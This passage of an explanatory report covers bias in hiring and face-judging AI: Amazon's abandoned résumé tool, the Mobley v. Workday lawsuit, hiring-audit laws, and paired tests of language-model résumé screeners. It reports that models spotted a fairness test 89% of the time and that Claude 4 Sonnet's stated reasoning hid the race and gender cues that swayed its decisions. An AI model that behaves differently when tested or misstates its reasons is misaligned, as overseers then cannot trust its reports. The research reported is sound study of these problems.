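Models that refuse to judge a face may still draw a stereotype. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked image generators from OpenAI and Google to make artificial faces look like people with or without a criminal record. Both complied more than 97% of the time. A separate classifier could tell the two sets apart with 86% accuracy for OpenAI's pictures and 77% for Google's, where guessing would give 50%. The models evidently associate a certain appearance with criminality, but the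 researchers had asked them to depict it, and they did not report whether the effect differed by race.

A common objection is that forced-choice lists create these results. Few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being," so a model with only that alternative to seven insults may pick an insult because no label fits well. This is a good reason to ignore the overall rates, but it explains differences between groups less well, since the list is the same for every face. Even so, the list can change which group gets the most crime labels. White people received the most in OpenAI's test, and Black people usually did in Birhane and colleagues' study.

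SteerViT always has to point somewhere, so Azizi and colleagues tested the objection more directly by training a version that could decline. It learned to refuse prompts such as "the criminal," but the racial gap in where it pointed stayed at about 10 points. The gap fell to 1.4 points only when they also trained the model to treat the four people alike. Similarly, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which used written questions, found that adding a neutral answer rarely changed the measured bias by more than five points. Forced choice therefore exaggerates how often models call people criminal, but it does not explain all of the racial difference.

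### Harm in use and the EU ban

The closest documented parallel to harm from a "criminal" label occurred in 2015, when Google's photo app labeled pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas." This was a representational harm to real users. The wrongful arrests after face searches resulted from mistaken identity, not from software judging anyone's character.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics to predict whether a person will commit a crime. A police force that used software like Wu and Zhang's to rate strangers' faces would almost certainly break this rule. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

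The EU AI Act bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover software that helps a person assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. It is less clear whether the ban covers tools like COMPAS, which also use a criminal record. The Act allows police tools that predict offending without relying solely on profiling, but it classes them as high-risk and sets requirements such as human oversight. It also exempts systems developed only for scientific research, so it would not have stopped Wu and Zhang's experiment. A photo app that labels a user's picture "criminal" would probably fall outside the ban, because nobody is using it to predict a crime.

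## Résumé-scoring products: Amazon's abandoned tool and the case against Workday

Résumé-scoring software rates job applicants so that recruiters can focus on the most promising. Amazon abandoned an experimental version by early 2017, after finding that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's." Workday, which sells hiring software to thousands of employers, has been fighting a lawsuit since 2023 over whether its tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and more recently by sex. No court has found Workday's software discriminatory.

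### Amazon's experiment

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's tool comes from a Reuters article, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. In 2014 Amazon began building software to automate the search for good applicants, using a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The software rated candidates from one to five stars. One source said Amazon wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those applicants.

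The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data came from ten years of applications, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realized that the system was not treating men and women alike when rating applicants for software and other technical jobs. It penalized the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain," and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as common programming languages, but favored verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured."

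Amazon edited the models to treat the known problem terms neutrally, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon kept a much weaker version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

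Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates," though it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. Nobody has identified a woman who lost a job because of the tool or published the size of the penalty. The case is therefore useful mainly as an example of how a hiring model can become biased, and is poor evidence of harm to applicants.

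### How a model learns to prefer men

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 men and 200 women. It hired 160 of the men (20%) and 20 of the women (10%), and within each sex, the words on a résumé were unrelated to whom it hired.

For each word, a simple text model divides the share of hired applicants' résumés that contain it by the share of rejected applicants' résumés that do. If the word is on a new applicant's résumé, the model multiplies that applicant's estimated odds of getting the job by the result.

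| Term | Men who use it | Women who use it | Share of the 180 hired | Share of the 820 rejected | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 720 | 180 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 1.00 |
| executed | 400 | 20 | 45.6% | 41.2% | 1.11 |
| women's | 0 | 50 | 2.8% | 5.5% | 0.51 |
| Name of a women's college | 0 | 30 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0.51 |
| softball | 10 | 40 | 3.3% | 5.4% | 0.62 |

The model has no field for gender, but the word "women's" on a résumé halves an applicant's odds because the company used to hire a smaller share of the applicants who included it. "Python," the only term obviously related to the job, makes no difference because nearly every applicant lists it.

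If an engineer now deletes "women's," the college and softball remain. For a woman with both on her résumé, the model multiplies the odds by 0.51 and then by 0.62, which reduces her estimated chance of being hired from the overall 18% to about 6%. That is lower than the 10% of women the company hired, because the model in effect counts her gender twice. A more sophisticated model would avoid the double counting, but it would still tend to use the proxies, since they predict the company's past decisions.

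The engineer could delete those terms too, but among 50,000 terms, many weak clues can add up to a good guess at someone's gender. Some of the clues, such as a career break or a particular specialty, may also contain information an employer wants. It is safer to test the finished model by comparing its scores for men and women, or for résumés that differ only in their signs of gender, as researchers have since done with language models.

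This penalty arises because the invented company hired women at a lower rate than men. A shortage of women in the data would not produce it by itself. If the company had hired 20% of both sexes, every factor in the table would be 1, even with four male applicants for every woman. The model can't distinguish a lower rate caused by prejudice from one caused by a real difference in qualifications.

By contrast, a model that looks for résumés similar to those of existing staff can penalize a word simply because few employees have used it. A shortage of women on staff is therefore enough to make it penalize words found mainly on women's résumés. The civil liberties lawyer Rachel Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argued that such software is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the makeup of the current workforce. Dastin's article does not specify which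 kind of model Amazon built.

Learned proxies are harder to find than an explicit rule. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that asked applicants for their date of birth and rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The EEOC settled its case against the company in 2023, and many news reports called it the agency's first about AI discrimination in hiring, although the discrimination was obvious to anyone who read the rule. Nobody could have found Amazon's penalty by reading a list of the data fields its models used.

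### Derek Mobley's complaint

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and he says every one turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes some of these applications. Mobley applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that allegedly mirrored those of the contract work he was already doing for the company. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. He argued that software could infer his race from the college and his age from the year, much as Amazon's tool marked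 down graduates of women's colleges.

Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed in July 2024 without deciding whether Workday's tools were biased. Lin compared Mobley's rejections to a single employer turning down more than 100 qualified applicants like him. She also accepted the complaint's references to Amazon's tool as some support for the claim that an apparently neutral algorithm could have caused the disparity.

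But the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the disparate impact claims. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, but under the law, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it.

### When a software vendor counts as an employer

US job discrimination laws mainly restrict employers, and Workday was not the company hiring. Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find candidates for its customers. But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

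This does not make every software company liable. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. According to the complaint, Workday's tools went beyond applying the employer's criteria by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Workday argued that the laws hold employers responsible for what their agents do without making the agents liable, and that any gap was for Congress to fill. Lin tested this argument with a hypothetical vendor that deliberately screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling its customers. The customers would not be guilty of intentional discrimination because they would not know about it, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was.

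That is a persuasive reason for covering vendors, but it applies to Workday only if employers delegated screening to its software, which the plaintiffs still have to prove.

### The age discrimination collective

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must actively join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and "were denied employment recommendations." An applicant meets that last condition if:

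- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire; and
- the employer received the result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and a résumé and rates the match "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Lin said a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but told the two sides to work out the cutoff. The group could be much larger if only "strong" counts as a recommendation, because everyone rated "good" could then join.

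Workday had argued that the applicants were "dissimilar in virtually all the ways that matter," according to Law360's *Workday Says AI-Hiring Suit Inappropriate For Collective Action* (2025). They had different qualifications, and some had received interviews or job offers. Lin replied that they shared the central question of whether the AI disadvantaged older people. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so even an unqualified applicant could ask the court to stop the practice, though perhaps not to award damages.

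The standard of proof at this stage was low, and the main consequence was that potential members would be told about the case. Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so hundreds of millions of people might be invited to join. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to do so, according to a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs (2026), and more than 15,000 joined.

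The age claim could still fail even if Workday's software is biased, because a higher court may decide that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact. Workday cited two federal appeals courts that had ruled this way. Lin disagreed with them, and in March 2026 she again ruled that the law protects applicants, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

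### The June 2026 ruling

By 2026 three more named plaintiffs had joined Mobley, and the case had grown to include claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. Workday argued that California's law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. On June 22, Lin rejected that argument because the company allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she also held that California law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. The plaintiffs can therefore rely less on federal law.

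Lin also allowed a claim about proxies for disability. A plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as another example. A gap can lower a score even if the software has no information about the person's health.

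Workday won on two points. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, and she struck out a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve class actions as well. Class members are normally included unless they opt out, so the number of participants could be far larger than 15,000. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce their biases, which Workday disputes. They also cited a Workday witness who said that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million job offers.

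### Workday's defense

Workday says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers control whom they reject. It told Fortune (2025) that its AI compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and that Workday does not train it to use or even identify race, age or disability. Workday also says it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups.

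It made its most detailed case against group treatment on November 10, 2026, in two filings summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). They concern three features:

- Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting;
- Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an open position;
- Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider.

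More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. Workday says that two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. A ruling about one feature at one employer might therefore prove little about other features or employers.

Many Workday customers do not use its AI. *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Marbella, 2026) reports that the city of Baltimore uses Workday but has not adopted its AI résumé screening, and that a University of Maryland spokeswoman said the same of the parts of its system that use Workday. Workday argues that for the great majority of the 15,000 people in the age collective, "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had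 enabled one of the AI features and nearly 500 that had not. The applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups.

This is a strong answer to the reasoning that kept the case alive in 2024. Lin had inferred possible bias partly because all of Mobley's rejections involved Workday. If most of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had not switched on the AI, the shared platform is weak evidence that the AI caused a rejection. A rejection in the middle of the night might come from a rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a required license. Under Lin's spreadsheet example, Workday would not be liable for that.

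The design of Candidate Skills Match also weakens the comparison with Amazon. A tool that compares a résumé with a job posting does not obviously need to be trained on the employer's past hiring decisions. It could still be biased, for example if it recognized a skill less reliably when older applicants used an outdated name for it, but the plaintiffs would have to show this.

However, the comparison of 112 and 500 employers does not show that the features are harmless. In 2024 the platform had about 13 applications for every job offer, so rejection was the normal result with or without AI. People who join a lawsuit about rejections will also report many of them. A better test would compare the AI's ratings of different groups, or each group's interview rate at the same employer before and after it turned on a feature.

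Even the simplest comparison is difficult for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the two sides exchanged do not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025, Lin suggested that graduation years and work histories could help identify older applicants. Such estimates would be imprecise but might be good enough to calculate an impact ratio.

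Lin is due to hear arguments about the class actions and the age collective on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, applicants would have to sue separately, which few could afford, but the court would not have decided whether the software is fair. If the plaintiffs win, they would still have to prove discrimination.

### New York City's audit law

Lawsuits are a slow way to check hiring software, and applicants seldom know that an employer has used it. New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make information about these tools public in advance. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers using a covered automated tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, post the results and notify candidates.

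The auditor calculates selection rates or scoring rates, and impact ratios, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law does not require a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply, although the result might help someone sue under another law. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, two of the main grounds in the Workday case. The law also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, which gives employers a reason to say their recruiters make the real decisions.

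The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that in a review of 32 companies, the city had found one possible violation, while the state auditors found 17. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that ignores the law may therefore be harder to catch than one that publishes a flawed audit.

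The city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but these are a weak deterrent if it rarely finds violations.

### State and federal law

Some states have instead applied their discrimination laws directly to AI. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. But an applicant who sues still needs evidence of discrimination, which the Workday plaintiffs have struggled to obtain.

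The federal government, by contrast, has retreated from disparate impact enforcement. The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case but later deleted its guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the EEOC's selection guidelines and the plan to rescind them went further.

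These changes leave applicants with less federal help, though they can still bring private lawsuits like Mobley's. An agency can investigate an employer's records before anyone sues, while an applicant usually knows only about their own rejection. Losing that help therefore matters more for hiring software than for an openly discriminatory rule like iTutorGroup's.

Another lawsuit does not require proof of bias. In January 2026, applicants sued the hiring platform Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Marbella reports. They say that the profiles it used to rank them were legally credit reports, which would give them the right to see the information and correct mistakes. Winning would not necessarily let applicants see how a platform treated other groups.

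### The EU's rules for hiring software

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for possible bias, manage known risks, keep technical records and design the product so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to tell applicants that the software is in use and assign trained staff to supervise it.

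These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postpones them to December 2, 2027. Unlike New York's law, the Act requires developers to look for problems before they sell a product. But it does not make employers publish impact ratios, so an outsider may still be unable to tell whether a tool selects one group less often than another.

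## Language models as résumé screeners

An employer can give a general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Claude, a job posting and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. Researchers use paired tests to find out whether race or gender affects the answer. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models this way. The only model from 2023 favored white-sounding names, while the later ones slightly favored Black-sounding names or showed no significant gap. Other studies have found that models rate Black men lower and suggest lower salaries for women. Nearly all of this research uses short, simple prompts, so it does not show how employers' own hiring systems treat applicants.

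### Paired tests of human employers

Researchers run a paired test of hiring by sending an employer equally good applications under different names. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

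Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, in four pairs for each job. Employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Employers contacted men and women at the same rate on average, but some companies favored men and others favored women.

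The same design suits language models. An employer might notice two identical résumés, but a model that processes each one in a separate session has no access to the other, so the researcher can change only the name.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues started with about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

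Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly, so chance is very unlikely to explain the imbalance. The table shows the results for eight of the models, in percentage points.

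| Model | Released | Accepted | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | Not significant | 0.53 for women |
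| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

Nine of the 13 later models favored Black names and none favored white names, though two of those nine results are no longer significant when adjusted for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women.

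Most of these gaps are small by the four-fifths rule. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap, the impact ratio for white names is about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, so the impact ratio for men is 0.79, just below the 0.80 threshold.

GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is almost the same size as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. (Gao and colleagues call the model's gap larger because they compare it with an adjusted estimate of 1.6 points.) The similarity may be a coincidence, because the model accepted 91% of applicants and so did very little screening. Another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120b, accepted 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, an unexplained difference given that the prompt was supposedly the same.

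### Did newer training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. In their account, early models copied the prejudices in that text, later training pushed them too far the other way, and the newest models are moving toward neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly by comparing the same model before and after post-training. The two Llama models in the table came from the same company four months apart, and only the smaller one favored Black names, so a model's age cannot be the whole explanation.

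One model is weak evidence about a whole generation, and other studies of models from that period do not show a preference for men. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, and found them 14% more likely overall to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), the JobFair benchmark found GPT-3.5 biased against men in every industry tested, and a study by Rozado found that nearly all of 22 models preferred women. The preference for men that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo may therefore depend on their prompt or résumés. There is less evidence against the racial reversal, but the evidence for it also comes from that one model.

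### Is a tilt toward a disadvantaged group unfair?

Gao and colleagues argue that a screener should not favor either group, and US law supports this position. Kline and colleagues explain that an employer violates the Civil Rights Act, at least nominally, if its decision to contact someone depends on the person's perceived race or sex.

The small advantage that newer models give Black applicants could make up for some of the discrimination they still face from human employers, but it is poorly targeted because that discrimination is concentrated in certain companies. The same advantage everywhere would do too little at the worst companies and would disadvantage white applicants at companies that had treated everyone alike. Nobody chose the size of the advantage, and it can change when an employer rewords the prompt.

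### Tests that found the opposite

Some screening software never asks a model for a yes or no. An embedding model measures how similar each résumé is to the posting, much as CLIP compares a picture with a phrase, and the software ranks the résumés by the result. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models on more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men fared worst. (The 85.1% is a share of statistical tests. It does not mean that 85% of the selected applicants were white.)

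The racial preference may partly reflect how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. When they matched the names' frequencies differently, the race favored in most tests could change.

Other tests have found a bias against one combination of race and gender. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by An and others in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. As in Gender Shades, a test of race or gender alone could miss the bias against Black men.

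Bias can also depend on what the model has to decide. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men. The male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers used the same adjectives for both sexes, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

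Most of the models Gerszberg and colleagues tested likewise offered women less pay, even though the models were more likely to hire women. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. An employer that tested only interview decisions would see a preference for women and miss the lower pay.

### The wording of the job posting

In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the job posting as well as the candidate. Six small models that anyone can download rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Women's average rating was 7.53 for postings with words such as "collaborative" and 6.72 for postings with words such as "competitive." Men's average fell less, from 7.11 to 6.85, and that change was not significant.

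For race, the researchers compared postings that welcomed applicants from underrepresented backgrounds with postings for the same jobs that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style."

| Candidate | Inclusive posting | "Cultural fit" posting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

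Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for nonwhite candidates, whose ratings fell the most. But white candidates had the lowest rating for both kinds of posting, and the "cultural fit" wording mostly removed the large advantage that the inclusive wording had given nonwhite candidates. In addition, the model rated whether the job suited the candidate rather than the reverse, so it might rate a posting lower for a Black candidate because the company sounds unwelcoming.

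### How the test changes the result

Kitahara and Yamaguchi told the models each candidate's race, while Gao and colleagues signaled it with names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that this choice affects conclusions about bias. They asked three models for advice on health, salaries and legal problems, and indicated the user's race by a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label.

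Changing how a user's race was signaled affected the answers more than changing the race itself. When the signal was the same, the patterns of answers for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. When the race was the same but the signal differed, the correlation was about 0.66. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals made the answers more favorable to Black users and others made them less favorable. The study did not cover hiring, but its findings are a good reason to expect that a test using names and a test using labels will give different results.

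Studies may also disagree because some have the model judge candidates separately and others side by side. In an earlier experiment on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same profiles under different names, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings.

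None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any gap larger than half a percentage point. Ratings may have slightly favored Black names, by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. These results are among the most reassuring for recent models, but the hiring tests used only 12 invented résumés.

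Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. This was more than any racial difference in the rankings, but the data were insufficient to establish that order really had a larger effect than race.

Models also usually identified an obvious test. After a model had ranked four identical résumés with names from different races, the researchers asked what the request was for, and 89% of the time it described a test of fairness or bias. It ranked the four candidates as equal every time, but it did the same when the résumés differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. A side-by-side test with identical résumés therefore cannot show whether a model has one. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker candidates, after which the models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time.

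A mistake in an experiment's design can also produce results that look like bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to drop by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. But the Black and white names in that part of the experiment were on different résumés. Once they corrected for this, the difference almost disappeared.

### More realistic applications

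An employer's system may include a company's hiring criteria, hide applicants' names or combine the model's answer with other scores. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that such details can matter. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, the models they tested had almost no bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, several models began to favor Black and female candidates despite the warning. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Removing the language about diversity from the company description made little difference.

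Their prompts still lacked a detailed job description. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) came closer to real hiring by using résumés from actual applicants who had stated their race or gender, and found that models' scores differed between groups. But real applicants' qualifications also differ, so this method cannot isolate the effect of race as a paired test can.

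### Attempts to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Gerszberg and colleagues tried this and also asked for reasons. Neither reliably reduced the bias across models, and asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, asking three commercial models for reasons removed the gap that one company's description had caused, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

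Reading a model's reasons is not a reliable way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Deleting names does not remove the bias, because the models also favored candidates whose résumés listed a historically Black college.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Their method has three steps:

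1. Run the model on texts about people of two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and average the numbers for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction that tracks race.
2. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
3. When the model reads a new résumé, move its numbers to that midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

If **v** is the original list, **u** is the direction (scaled to length one) and *b* is the midpoint, the new list is

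**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

The product **v** · **u** measures how far along the direction a résumé lies. Suppose white candidates' résumés average 4 and Black candidates' résumés average 2. The midpoint is 3, so the method moves a résumé at 4 down by one and a résumé at 2 up by one. Both are then at 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them.

The researchers made this change throughout the model, for both race and gender. It usually cut the gap to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5, and it also worked when the only hint of race was the applicant's college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But making the change requires access to the model's internal numbers. An employer has that access if it has downloaded the model, but for most commercial models only the developer does.

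### When a person makes the final choice

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether that protects applicants from a biased model. They recruited 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 jobs, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. Each task had five candidates. Two were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), all four equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified. Participants had to pick three, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose more men from one group than from the other.

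Participants first chose candidates without help, then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers had set these recommendations, basing the moderate level of bias on tests of real embedding models. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favored white candidates for high-status jobs.

| Type of recommendation | Recommendations favored white candidates | Participants favored white candidates |
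|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People largely copied the bias in the recommendations when it was moderate, in either direction, and resisted only a little when it was severe. Some even changed their choices to match recommendations they rated as poor.

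This is good evidence that a human reviewer may not correct a biased model, but the experiment probably made the recommendations unusually influential. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could easily break a tie by following the AI, without choosing a worse candidate. They also had only four minutes for each task and were not hiring for their own company. A manager who will have to work with the new employee might read the résumés more carefully, or might be just as rushed.

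University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing reduced bias by 13%, and suggests that employers could include such tests in training. The evidence for this reduction is weak, because none of the direct comparisons between people who took the test first and people who took it afterward was statistically significant.

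## Black patients missing from clinical trials and medical data

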